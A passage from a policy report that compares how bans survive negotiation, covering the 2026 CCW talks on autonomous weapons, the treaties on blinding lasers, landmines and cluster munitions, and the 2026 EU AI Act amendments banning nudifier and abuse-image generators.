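In March 2026 the chair acknowledged that the UN Secretary-General's 2026 deadline for a binding treaty would "realistically be missed" (Al-Monitor, 2026), and noted how hard it was to get consensus even on non-binding elements. In September he told the parties that each delegation had made difficult concessions and that the report put them in a stronger position than ever. Britain called the report a "significant milestone" and wanted to preserve the consensus behind it.

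Their case rests largely on the report's support from Russia, China and the United States, which develop these weapons or could do so on a large scale. A stricter treaty without those three countries might bind mainly countries that have no plans for such weapons. The definition is also useful to anyone who later writes a ban, because governments have already spent years arguing over its wording.

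In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch regretted that the report did not reflect all the progress made but considered it a sufficient foundation for negotiations, and Austria said much the same. Both critics feared that further discussion without a mandate to negotiate a treaty would leave the same disagreements in place, and Austria said so directly.

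The report's practical value therefore depended on whether treaty negotiations followed, in which the lost paragraphs could come back as proposals. Without negotiations, governments could cite the report as proof that they had dealt with the problem, and its restated prohibitions would replace the ones that campaigners wanted. The qualifiers made it easier to use the report this way. The parties were to endorse the elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", so a government could endorse every paragraph without promising to put any of them in a treaty.

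### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's parties met in Geneva from 16 November for a Review Conference, held every few years. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian. Russia and the United States sought to block binding rules.

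Halfway through the week, the Stop Killer Robots campaign counted 98 states that supported a binding text (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The Guardian reported that more than 100 states wanted a new law. They would very likely have won a majority vote.

The talks ended just before 5am on 21 November, after negotiators failed in an all-night session to overcome Russian objections. The parties adopted a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributed the weaker agreement to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

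The new mandate goes slightly further than the old one, because the group must now write the instrument by 2028 rather than formulate "elements of an instrument". But the parties left it to the group to recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). If the group makes that recommendation by consensus, as it does its other work, a single state can block a recommendation for a binding text.

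This probably gives opponents of a treaty a second chance to weaken the prohibitions. They can accept firmer wording while the document might still be voluntary, then ask for softer wording if it starts to look binding. Supporters may have to choose between giving up a ban on targeting people to get a treaty and keeping the ban in a voluntary document. The CCW has produced a weapons ban before, but states have also made such treaties outside it, so supporters have an alternative if the group fails again.

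The chair's argument for the September report looks a little weaker after November, because the report's most reluctant supporters still did not agree to negotiate a treaty. The consensus behind the report may have helped the parties move from elements to an instrument, but they could have agreed on that anyway, since the new mandate commits none of them to a binding result.

### The five survival measures

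| Measure | Campaigners' ban | Red Cross proposal | Rolling text, December 2025 | Report, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Fully autonomous weapons | Unpredictable systems and systems that target people | Uses that humanitarian law forbids; effects that cannot be anticipated and limited; making or transferring weapons that cannot comply | Mostly a restatement of existing law; no ban on autonomous weapons as such |
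| Actors | All states that join | All states that join | States, parties to conflicts and individuals | The same, though Turkey accepts each "must" only within a state's existing obligations |
| Exceptions | None | None for the two bans; limits on other systems | Small stocks for training and countermeasures | The definition appears to leave out attacks on a specific group of targets that people have chosen |
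| Verb | "ban" | "prohibit" | "It is prohibited" for unlawful uses; human control "is needed" | "must" in several paragraphs and "should" in others |
| Legal status | Proposal for a treaty | Proposal for a treaty | Chair's working text | Non-binding report; the legal force of the instrument due by 2028 is undecided |

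## Survival: the bans on blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions

Campaigners most often cite the treaties on blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions as models for a treaty on autonomous weapons, which the CCW's own talks have so far failed to ban. The CCW's parties agreed on the laser ban in 1995 under the consensus rule. Governments went outside the CCW to negotiate the landmine treaty of 1997 and the cluster munitions treaty of 2008. All three treaties still contain a flat prohibition, though the drafters of each had to decide how much to concede for it and which countries to proceed without.

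### What the laser protocol forbids

Protocol IV to the CCW forbids states to use certain laser weapons or to transfer them to anyone. Doswald-Beck (1996), in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, reproduces the text and recounts the negotiations, which she followed for the ICRC. The definition has several conditions:

- The weapon's makers must have "specifically designed" it to blind, although blinding can be just one of its combat functions.
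- The blindness must be permanent, so an army may still dazzle people for a few seconds.
- The weapon must work against "unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye or an eye behind glasses or contact lenses.

A separate article exempts blindness that is an "incidental or collateral effect" of legitimate laser use, including use against optical equipment. Armies can therefore keep range-finders, target designators and lasers that destroy sensors. They may also use a laser to kill a soldier, a result that Crootof (2015) calls "morally bizarre" in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*.

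The wording on optical equipment is the weakest part of the text. A laser aimed at a camera damages the camera, but one aimed at binoculars passes through them and blinds the person holding them. Doswald-Beck argues that this blinding would be deliberate and so can't count as incidental. That seems the better reading, but *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995) reports that campaigners at the talks thought the exemption left these weapons almost unregulated.

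The early drafts went further. In 1994 the ICRC proposed a rule that did not mention design: "Blinding as a method of warfare is prohibited." The chair's draft of January 1995 had one article against the act of blinding and another against the weapon. Britain and the United States feared that a soldier who accidentally blinded someone with a range-finder would face war crimes charges. The negotiators kept the prohibition on the weapon but replaced the one on the act with a duty to take "all feasible precautions", which is a standard. They also left out a ban on production, which ten states wanted and four opposed because it would require inspections.

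A late change strengthened the ban on blinding lasers. The American delegation said that "specifically designed" covered any weapon that had blinding as one of its functions, while France took the phrase to mean "exclusively designed". The ICRC persuaded delegates to write the American meaning into the article. Otherwise an army could have kept a blinding laser rifle by giving it a second function.

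### Why the major powers gave up blinding lasers

In January 1995 the United States was the only country to oppose the protocol openly. It changed its mind on 1 September, three weeks before the final conference. In between, Human Rights Watch had published details of ten American laser programmes, and 51 members of Congress had written to the Secretary of Defense. A Chinese company had also begun marketing a portable laser that could "injure or dizzy" an enemy's eyes. Doswald-Beck thinks this helped the ban, because many governments had assumed such weapons were still science fiction.

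The Pentagon also found that it didn't need blinding lasers. An official told Arkin that blinding made many people uncomfortable and that there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it. The Army then cancelled a laser rifle programme that it had expected to cost $250 million, little more than a month after awarding the first production contract.

The ICRC warned that a blinding laser would cost no more than an ordinary rifle, so any technological lead would be short. *Precedent for Preemption*, a 2015 Human Rights Watch memo to CCW delegates, argues that this helped convince armed forces that they would be better off if nobody had the weapon.

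The decision was easier because no army yet depended on blinding lasers. But their low military value probably mattered more, since the United States had already sent prototypes to the Gulf War and was ready to start production. The ban's definition closely follows the Pentagon's September announcement, so the country most likely to block the ban had largely written its definition, though it still gave up a real weapon.

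Crootof wrote in 2015 that no party had ever violated the protocol and that no state had used a permanently blinding laser in war.

### Landmines: leaving the CCW

The same CCW conference failed to ban anti-personnel mines. It ended in May 1996 with new limits on their use, although more than 40 states already wanted a complete ban (Maslen and Herby, *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*, 1998). That October, Canada invited supporters of a ban to Ottawa. Its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised the delegates by closing the meeting with a request that governments return before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty.

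The new forum changed who wrote the draft and who could vote on it. Austria wrote the text, starting from a full prohibition. At a conference in Brussels in June 1997, 97 of the 156 states present signed a declaration supporting a comprehensive ban. Only states that supported the declaration could take part fully in the final negotiation, held in Oslo that September. Other states could only observe. If the participants couldn't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority could decide.

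The states negotiating the landmine ban in Oslo never voted, Velin (1997) reports in *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process*. But because a vote was possible, the chair, Jacob Selebi of South Africa, could go by the majority's position. An amendment needed roughly 60 votes from about 90 participants. African states made up about a third of the participants and wanted no exceptions, so a government that wanted one had to win over nearly everyone else. A single state could not get a paragraph added in Oslo, whereas under the consensus rule a single state can get one removed.

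The ban's core became firmer during drafting. Austria's first draft said "it is prohibited to use" the mines because they were excessively injurious and indiscriminate. Some governments disliked the implication that they had been breaking the law, so Austria replaced the sentence with a promise "never under any circumstances" to use them. Austria also removed "primarily" from the CCW's definition, which covered only mines "primarily designed" to be set off by a person and so left armies room to claim that a mine had another main purpose. In exchange, the definition leaves out anti-vehicle mines fitted with devices that explode when someone tampers with the mine.

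### The exceptions the United States asked for

The United States joined the process only for the final session in Oslo. Its main requests were:

- an exception for Korea
- permission to keep anti-tank systems that scatter anti-personnel mines around the anti-tank ones
- a nine-year delay for some of the obligations
- a right to leave the treaty quickly, including during a war

The Arms Control Association's *The Ottawa Landmine Treaty* explains that the draft allowed devices attached to or placed under an anti-tank mine to protect it, and that the American delegation's second request was to add "or near". An anti-personnel mine near an anti-tank mine would then have counted as a protective device. One negotiator told Velin that this was like "painting the word 'dog' on the side of a cow".

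The case for Korea was stronger. A Pentagon spokesman quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Prevails on Land Mines but Takes Heavy Fire* said that a million soldiers faced the border and that mines would slow an attack until other weapons arrived. Mines in a guarded border strip also do much less harm to civilians than mines scattered over farmland in Angola. But many countries have a hostile neighbour, and one unnamed state asked for the right to use mines in "exceptional circumstances for its national security". If the participants had accepted an exception for the Korean border, they would have had trouble explaining why other borders didn't qualify. Schelling's point about limits applies here, since "no mines" was the only position that didn't require comparing borders.

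The conference gave the United States 24 more hours to find support, which angered campaigners, and then refused the exceptions. When talks resumed on 17 September, delegates adopted the treaty in under half an hour, according to Peace Magazine. The treaty's only exceptions are for transferring mines to destroy them and for keeping the minimum number needed to train people in clearance. Several delegations took that number to mean one or two thousand.

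Most of the countries with the largest armies stayed out of the treaty, including the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and both Koreas. Accepting the exceptions the United States wanted would probably have brought in only the United States. Delegates told Velin that China and Russia would not sign any clear ban in the near future.

### Cluster munitions: what the definition leaves out

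Cluster munitions are bombs, shells or rockets that scatter smaller explosives over a wide area. Some of these don't explode at first and later kill civilians. In November 2006, after the CCW had made little progress on cluster munitions, Norway announced separate talks, later called the Oslo Process. The CCW then started its own work on the weapons. *How the Cluster Munition Ban Was Won* (Borrie, 2008) reports that the CCW's one-page working definition contained 40 square brackets around unsettled wording.

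The Oslo Process began with a standard when 46 states agreed in February 2007 to ban cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians". Several governments hoped to show that the harm caused by their own weapons was acceptable. The organisers dropped the phrase from their next draft, which defined all cluster munitions as banned and left three spaces for exclusions. A government that wanted to keep a weapon therefore had to argue for it in front of the ICRC and campaigners. Exclusions for types such as smoke and flare munitions soon filled two of the spaces.

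The third went to weapons that meet all of these conditions, as set out in the Dublin Diplomatic Conference's *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008):

- fewer than ten explosive submunitions
- more than four kilograms for each submunition
- a design that detects and attacks a single target
- an electronic self-destruct mechanism
- an electronic feature that deactivates a submunition if it fails to explode

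This was a small concession to countries, including some American allies, that owned or wanted shells with a few large submunitions that each search for a vehicle. Several governments also wanted to keep the M85, a bomblet with a self-destruct feature, until a technical study showed, using test data and evidence from Lebanon, that the feature was not reliable enough. The M85 is far too light to qualify for the exclusion. Norway's proposed weight condition was missing from the chair's text in the first week in Dublin, but its return in the second week made the exclusion narrower.

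The Cluster Munition Coalition (2008) reported from the talks that Germany, Japan, Sweden and others also asked for a transition period in which they could keep using cluster munitions. They didn't get one, although the treaty gives parties eight years to destroy their stocks.

### Joint operations with countries outside the treaty

The treaty forbids parties to assist anyone with a banned activity. The United States stayed away from the talks but warned its allies that this would make joint military operations difficult. The allies secured protection for their soldiers in Article 21, which allows military cooperation with non-parties that might use cluster munitions. A party still may not use or transfer the weapons itself, or "expressly request" their use when the choice of munitions is entirely its own.

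In a hypothetical case, a British officer under fire radios an American aircraft for help. The officer can't ask for cluster bombs if the officer alone chooses the munitions. If the officer asks only for support and the American crew decides to drop cluster bombs, Article 21 protects the officer.

Campaigners criticised the clause sharply, and it does weaken the promise not to assist. The landmine treaty has a similar promise but no such clause. Canada instead stated when it ratified the treaty that merely taking part in a UN operation with a mine-using state would not count as assistance. This approach kept the treaty's text simpler but left each government to interpret its own duties.

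Article 21 was probably worth accepting. It helped keep Britain, France and Germany in a treaty that 107 governments adopted, and it gave none of them permission to use cluster munitions. The major users and producers outside the talks, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel, did not join.

### The withdrawals

No state left the landmine treaty or the cluster munition treaty until March 2025, when Lithuania's withdrawal from the cluster munition treaty took effect. Later that year Lithuania, Latvia, Estonia, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the landmine treaty, and by February 2026 all five had left. They all border Russia, which never joined the landmine treaty and has laid mines across large parts of Ukraine since its invasion in 2022.

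The landmine treaty requires six months' notice to withdraw, and a withdrawal can't take effect while the country is at war. Austria's first draft would have let a state leave after 90 days if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. The five countries were at peace, so they could withdraw. Ukraine had the most urgent reason to leave but couldn't because it was at war, so in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty, which has no procedure for suspension.

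These departures are fairly strong evidence that a ban the main military powers haven't joined is fragile in states near those powers. Finland gains no restraint from Russia by giving up its own mines, so the fear of retaliation that Scharre and Lamberth describe gives it no reason to stay. Russia, China and the United States have all joined the laser protocol, and no state has left it, but the low military value of blinding lasers may explain both facts. Norway also borders Russia and has stayed in the landmine treaty, so proximity alone doesn't explain the departures.

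The landmine ban may have had some influence on countries outside it. The ICBL (2016), the international campaign against landmines, said China had reported a stockpile of five million mines, compared with an earlier figure of 110 million from the campaign's own monitoring. Part of the difference may therefore be a correction. Whatever stigma these weapons carried did not stop Russia from using mines in Ukraine, or the United States from sending Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024.

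The withdrawals also strengthen the case for the exceptions that negotiators refused in 1997. A country that wants mines on one border has to leave the whole treaty, including the duties to clear mined land and help victims. With the "exceptional circumstances" clause, all five could have stayed. But the treaty would then have allowed mines whenever a government felt threatened, which is when governments want them. Leaving takes a public decision and six months' notice, and the ban remains intact for everyone else. Withdrawal therefore still seems better than an exception, as long as few countries leave. However, five neighbours left within months of each other, which suggests that one departure makes the next easier.

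### Where the comparison with software breaks down

Human Rights Watch argues that the laser protocol shows how states can ban a weapon in advance without holding back related technology. In reply, Crootof lists conditions that have helped weapons bans succeed, such as an ineffective weapon, an available alternative and violations that others can identify. Lasers met most of these conditions, but in her view autonomous weapons clearly meet only one, an active campaign for a ban. Autonomous weapons can react faster than people and work where people would die, and some armies already use them, so the chance to ban them before anyone depends on them has mostly passed.

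Human Rights Watch acknowledged that autonomous weapons could change warfare far more than blinding lasers could, and concluded that this made a ban more urgent. This is a good reason to want a ban, but it doesn't make one more likely, because governments find it harder to give up such weapons.

The other big difference is that inspectors may not be able to see what makes a robot lethal. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, a lethal and a non-lethal robot may differ by "a few lines of code or a switch", which an army could remove before an inspection and put back afterwards. The landmine treaty requires parties to report how many mines they hold and destroy them within four years, except for a small number kept for training. These rules depend on counting objects, so they don't work well for a program that anyone with access can copy in seconds.

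States can ban a weapon even when compliance is hard to inspect. The protocol on blinding lasers has no inspections, and during the landmine talks the ICRC urged states not to let arguments about verification delay the basic prohibition, because armies had largely respected older bans that had no verification. But blinding lasers and landmines leave physical evidence, such as a burned retina that doctors can examine or a mine that a deminer can photograph. A missile aimed by software can leave the same crater as one aimed by a person, so investigators would need the weapon's internal records, which the army that fired it controls.

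Definitions based on design also work poorly for AI. A laser built to blind people differs physically from a range-finder, at least to some extent, but the same targeting software can switch between advising a human operator and firing by itself. Drafters could instead ban a use, such as attacking people without a human decision, but outsiders would then have even less to inspect.

The negotiating methods don't depend on the technology. Supporters of a software ban could still start from a full prohibition, make each government argue for the exclusions it wants, and negotiate in a forum where no single state has a veto. They would also face the same choice about whether to proceed without major powers, whose absence would probably matter more because a few countries and companies build most of the advanced systems.

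### The five survival measures

| Measure | Blinding lasers, 1995 | Landmines, 1997 | Cluster munitions, 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Using or transferring lasers designed to blind permanently; production stays lawful | Using, developing, making, stockpiling or transferring anti-personnel mines | The same acts for cluster munitions |
| Actors | States that join | States that join, which must also stop people under their control | The same |
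| Exceptions | Incidental blinding, including from use against optical equipment | Small stocks for training; transfer for destruction; the definition leaves out anti-vehicle mines with anti-handling devices | Small stocks for training and countermeasures; transfer for destruction or training; the definition leaves out weapons with a few large, targeted submunitions; joint operations with non-parties |
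| Verb | "It is prohibited" for use; "shall not" for transfer | "undertakes never under any circumstances" | "undertakes never under any circumstances" |
| Legal status | Binding since 1998; the United States, Russia and China have joined | Binding since 1999; those three never joined, and five European states have left | Binding since 2010; those three never joined, and Lithuania has left |

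## After adoption: guidelines, amendments and new bans in the EU

The AI Act's bans kept changing after the law appeared in the Official Journal in July 2024. In February 2025 the Commission published guidelines on interpreting them. In 2026 Parliament and the Council amended the Act. They kept the eight original bans, postponed the duties on high-risk systems, and added bans on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent and on systems that make child sexual abuse material.

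An EU member state can't withdraw from an individual regulation the way a country can withdraw from the landmine treaty, so the Act's bans can weaken after adoption only if someone interprets them narrowly, amends them or fails to enforce them.

### How the Commission reads the bans

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain the eight bans in about 135 pages. They are dated 4 February 2025, two days after the bans began to apply. The Commission consulted companies, campaigners, academics, public authorities, Parliament and the member states. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the Commission wrote them partly for the authorities that enforce the bans, so a company that ignores them takes a risk.

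The Commission writes that it tried to interpret the bans "in a proportionate manner" that also promotes innovation, and that applying them "will require a case-by-case assessment". Some judgment is unavoidable, since even "No vehicles on the bridge" requires someone to decide whether a mobility scooter is a vehicle. But interpreting a ban proportionately can turn part of it into a standard.

The Act leaves it unclear whether police have their own exception from the ban on biometric categorisation. The Commission's summary describes an exception for labelling or filtering lawfully acquired datasets, "including in the area of law enforcement", which suggests that police have the same exception as everyone else. Under this stricter reading, they could label a lawful collection of photographs, but they couldn't run a suspect's face through software to guess the suspect's religion. The reading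 relies on a one-line summary, so a court may not give it much weight.

The Commission confirms that meeting either of the conditions in the social scoring clause is enough to trigger the ban, so a benefits office that uses claimants' shopping data can't defend itself by showing that the penalty was small. The Commission reads the ban on emotion recognition more narrowly, because it doesn't count fatigue as an emotion.

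The Commission lists predictions about places, companies and administrative offences as outside the scope of the predictive policing ban. Parliament's 2023 version had covered administrative offences, but the final Act refers only to criminal ones, so the Commission had little choice on that point.

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the Act's general exclusions, such as the one for national security, also limit every ban. The guidelines list another exclusion for personal, non-professional use, which later mattered for the bans added in 2026.

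### The Digital Omnibus kept the bans and postponed the duties

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) calls it the first substantive amendment to the AI Act. The regulation leaves unchanged the wording of the eight original bans, which have applied since 2 February 2025.

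The duties for high-risk uses such as policing, hiring and education were due to start on 2 August 2026 and now start on 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. The legislators said they delayed the duties because the technical standards and the national authorities were late.

The delay shows an advantage of bright-line prohibitions. A company can't easily prove that its risk management is good enough until a technical standard defines "good enough", but it doesn't need a standard to stop selling a banned product. The lack of authorities affected the bans too, but the EU didn't postpone them.

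The delay matters most for practices that Parliament had wanted to ban but negotiators classified as high-risk instead, such as emotion recognition by police. A further grace period exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties start, until their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

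Suppose that in November 2027 a manufacturer launches a camera that judges from people's faces whether they are about to start a fight. A police force that buys it has until August 2030 to comply. A shopping centre that buys the same model has no deadline as long as the design stays the same. According to a recital, one unit sold in time covers later units of the same model, so the manufacturer has a reason to launch early and keep the design unchanged.

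The grace period doesn't apply to the bans. If Parliament's ban on emotion recognition by police had survived, police would have had to switch off any such system in February 2025. Instead, the duties may not apply to some of those systems until August 2030. The rule against untargeted face searches in recordings is also postponed, so police with an older system may not have to follow it under the Act until then either.

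High-risk status is also easier to remove than a ban, because changing the list of bans takes a new law. The Commission can take a use off the high-risk list by a delegated act, a type of secondary legislation, if it shows that the use no longer poses a high risk and neither Parliament nor the Council objects within three months.

### The Grok images and the two new bans

The Commission's November 2025 proposal for the Omnibus contained no new bans. Its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) records that several respondents to the consultation on the Act, which had closed four months before the proposal, raised the problem of AI-generated nude images.

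In January 2026, sexual deepfakes made with Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, caused a public outcry. BABL AI's *EU Weighs Ban on ‘Nudification’ Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal* (2026), citing Politico, reports that members of the European Parliament called for a ban under the AI Act. X announced restrictions, but they didn't apply to people who used Grok's built-in assistant. The Commission said it was "looking into the matter".

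The Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms and search engines, already applied to X, and the Commission opened an investigation under it in January. But Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* explains that the Act does not always cover stand-alone apps that undress people in photographs. Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the Omnibus, told Euronews (2026) that there seemed to be a "lacuna in the law" and that the Omnibus was an opportunity to close it.

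Parliament and the Council each had their own version of the ban on AI "nudifier" apps, and the final text follows the Council's structure. The negotiators' four-column table of 8 May 2026, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), shows both versions next to an empty column for the Commission. Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push* credits McNamara with leading the measure, and he may well have been its main champion in Parliament. Since the governments wanted a ban too, it probably wasn't a concession they made to get Parliament to postpone the high-risk duties.

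The legislators moved quickly. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), members adopted their amendments on 26 March and approved the agreed text on 16 June. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) announced that the bans began to apply on 2 December. That was less than eleven months after members had called for them, whereas the original bans took more than three years to get from proposal to publication.

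The ban moved this quickly partly because of the scandal and partly because it was attached to the Omnibus, which Parliament and the Council had to finish before the high-risk duties took effect in August. The practice also had few defenders. Governments had fought to let their police keep facial recognition, but none had a reason to defend software that digitally undresses people in images.

### From "effective" to "reasonable and adequate" safeguards

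The ban was hard to word, even though nobody defended the practice it targeted. Almost any powerful image generator can produce a nude picture of a real person, so a ban on every system with that ability would cover most of the industry. In *Addition to the AI Act*, a policy brief for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) welcomed the ban but warned that it must not prohibit legitimate uses.

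Parliament's version covered systems that make realistic sexual images or videos of an identifiable person without that person's consent. It exempted anyone with "effective safety measures" against misuse. The Council's version covered systems "capable of generating, manipulating or reproducing" such material and added audio. It also had a separate ban for child sexual abuse material, which covered pictures of an invented child. Parliament's version left these out because it required an identifiable person.

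The Council defined "capable" narrowly. A system counted as capable if its maker intended it to produce the material, or if such output was foreseeable, users could reproduce it, and the system lacked "effective" safeguards. The final text drops the word "capable" but keeps both cases, and it replaces "effective" safeguards with "reasonable and adequate" ones.

The new adjectives weaken the ban because a safeguard can be reasonable without being effective. The same sentence requires safeguards to "reliably prevent" the material, but a recital accepts state-of-the-art measures that "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of producing it. The negotiators also dropped a sentence from the Council's recital that counted a result as reproducible even if users needed special prompts or repeated attempts to get it.

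Some loosening was justified, because no developer can promise that a filter will never fail, and a strict reading of "effective" might have banned every image generator. But much of the ban now depends on a standard, and regulators and companies will argue over how good a filter has to be.

The final text is stricter than Parliament's in one respect. Parliament's version would have exempted any supplier with effective safeguards, but under the final text safeguards do not exempt a system built to make the banned material.

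Three invented cases show where the ban is a bright line and where it isn't:

- **A website that offers to undress anyone in a photograph.** This is banned because producing the images is its purpose. If the owner says it is only for consenting adults, the recital calls for a reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent, and a tick-box probably wouldn't be enough.
- **A general image generator with a filter that users have learned to evade.** This is lawful if the safeguards were reasonable and adequate and the company acts on reports of misuse. If it leaves a well-known trick working for months, it probably breaks the ban.
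- **A sixteen-year-old who undresses a classmate's photograph at home.** The ban on use applies only to people who make the material on purpose, which he did. But the Act excludes personal, non-professional use, so it probably doesn't apply to him. Criminal law may.

The new bans therefore work mainly against suppliers. This is sensible because closing one website can stop thousands of users, but it does little about people who already have the software on their own computers.

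The ban on child sexual abuse material has an exception for cases where national law provides a defence. The Council had police investigations in mind. The final recital also covers people who test whether a system complies with the ban. Such testing almost always requires trying to make the system produce the material.

The Commission is still working out what these words require. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that a consultation on draft guidelines for the new bans runs until 8 January 2027. As with the original bans, companies had to comply before they had final guidance.

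### The Commission's review of the banned list

The Act requires the European Commission to review the list of bans every year. The Commission published its first review on 20 May 2026. To recommend a new ban, it had to find a harmful practice that the existing bans didn't cover and that other EU laws didn't deal with adequately.

It collected three kinds of evidence:

- **Member states.** Most of those at a meeting in May 2025 saw no need to change the list, and nine said the same in writing. One suggested a ban on AI systems intended to develop or distribute malware, which the Commission thought other laws already covered.
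- **A public consultation.** It drew 547 responses, and slightly more than 10% proposed further bans. Most respondents didn't ask to remove any.
- **Reports of incidents.** The Commission sorted 3,791 incidents from an OECD database, dated January 2024 to May 2025. It picked out about 30% for closer study, and around two thirds of those concerned practices that were banned or might deserve to be.

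The consultation is weaker evidence of satisfaction than it looks, because the Commission counted everyone who skipped the question as content with the list. The Commission acknowledges that the incident data is also limited. The database consists largely of news reports from around the world, which are often too short to show whether a ban would have applied.

The Commission found one potential gap, for systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent. It concluded that the existing bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people didn't cover these systems, because the systems don't manipulate the victims into doing anything. It read the same two bans more broadly for scams, such as a deepfake that impersonates a family member, and for the most harmful therapy chatbots. This let it put off a decision on new bans in those areas.

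The review came out too late to have much effect on the new bans. Parliament and the Council had already reached a provisional deal on them by 8 May, when the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) reported it. The scandal over Grok seems to have changed the list more than the procedure designed for that purpose did.

The Commission's answer on emotion recognition is the least convincing part of the review. Several respondents wanted to ban it in sensitive areas such as migration. The Commission saw no immediate need, citing a lack of evidence that high-risk status fails to protect people's rights. But the duties that come with that status had not begun to apply, so no such evidence could exist. With the duties postponed to December 2027, it can't appear before 2028. The Commission did mark the subject for further consideration, and the next review is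 due in 2026.

### Who enforces the bans

The bans had no working system of enforcement for their first 18 months. The rules on enforcing them applied only from 2 August 2026, and in May of that year member states were still choosing their enforcement authorities. Governments told the Commission that they had too little practical experience to judge whether the bans worked. Because an EU regulation applies directly in every member state, a victim could in principle have relied on a ban in court, but without a regulator's help.

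The Omnibus expanded the role of the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. The office now supervises most AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group, and those that are part of very large online platforms. It would normally supervise a chatbot on a social network, like Grok on X, although the first step in assessing such a chatbot is the platform's risk assessment under the Digital Services Act. If a national authority asks the AI Office to act, the office has four months to say whether it will.

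National authorities remain responsible for most of the rest, including a small undressing app built on another company's model. Enforcement against the apps that the Digital Services Act misses therefore depends on the authorities that were slowest to appear. Enforcement of most of the older bans does too, because national authorities also oversee the employers, police forces and benefits offices that might break them.

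*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine under the new bans as €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The enforcement rules had applied for only four months when those bans took effect, which is a short time to investigate and fine a company.

### Whether an unenforced ban has survived

A ban can work without fines. Companies with legal departments tend to drop a product that is clearly unlawful. Kaplow argues that people follow a rule more readily when they can find out what it requires, which applies well to a published list. A company that continues a banned practice also risks a penalty later, because the AI Office has five years to act, and for a continuing infringement that period starts only when the infringement ends.

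There is little evidence that the bans have changed what anyone does. Some of the incidents in the Commission's review, such as live facial recognition and emotion recognition at work, appeared to fall under existing bans. But most of the period it covered was before the bans applied, and many incidents happened outside Europe, so the review isn't evidence of either widespread violation or compliance.

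The lack of enforcement may even have helped the bans survive the 2026 amendments. Legislators postponed the high-risk duties, which were about to cost companies money. The bans had cost very few companies anything, so few had a reason to ask for their removal. The bans will face a harder test when a regulator fines a large company or stops a police force from using a system it has paid for. Someone will then have a strong reason to ask for an exception, and legislators have shown with the Omnibus that they can amend the Act within a year.

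The original bans have therefore survived as law. The 2026 amendments are decent evidence that the bans had no powerful opponents at the time, but weaker evidence that they would survive enforcement.

### The five survival measures

The eight original bans score the same on all five measures as they did in 2024. The table compares the versions of the new bans.

| Measure | Parliament, March 2026 | Council's position, 2026 | Final text, July 2026 |
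|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Systems that make realistic sexual images or videos of an identifiable person without consent | Systems "capable of" making or reproducing such images, video or audio, or child sexual abuse material | Systems that make either kind of material, if this is their purpose or a foreseeable result without adequate safeguards |
| Actors | Suppliers and users | Suppliers and users | Suppliers, and users who make the material on purpose; personal use is outside the Act |
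| Exceptions | Anyone with "effective" safety measures | Systems with "effective" safeguards, unless built for the purpose; defences in national law for child sexual abuse material | Systems with "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, unless built for the purpose; edits that don't expose more of the body; the same defences in national law |
| Verb | "shall be prohibited" | "shall be prohibited" | "shall be prohibited" |
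| Legal status | Negotiating position | Negotiating position | Binding; applies since 2 December 2026 |

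## From prohibition to disclosure: rules on releasing dangerous AI models

The EU's bans apply to uses of AI, such as scoring citizens or digitally undressing them in photographs. A red line on a dangerous capability would have to apply to what a model can do, such as give substantial help with biological weapons. The closest rule to this so far prohibits developers from releasing a model that poses an unacceptable risk of mass harm.

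California's legislature passed a ban on releasing AI models that are too dangerous in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in 2025, and the governor signed the bill only after lawmakers had agreed to rewrite it. Both states have now chosen to make the largest developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and neither forbids releasing a model because it is too dangerous. The EU has a release rule in a voluntary code, and many leading AI companies made a similar promise in Seoul in 2024, but both let the developer decide how much risk is too much.

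### SB 1047 from February to August 2024

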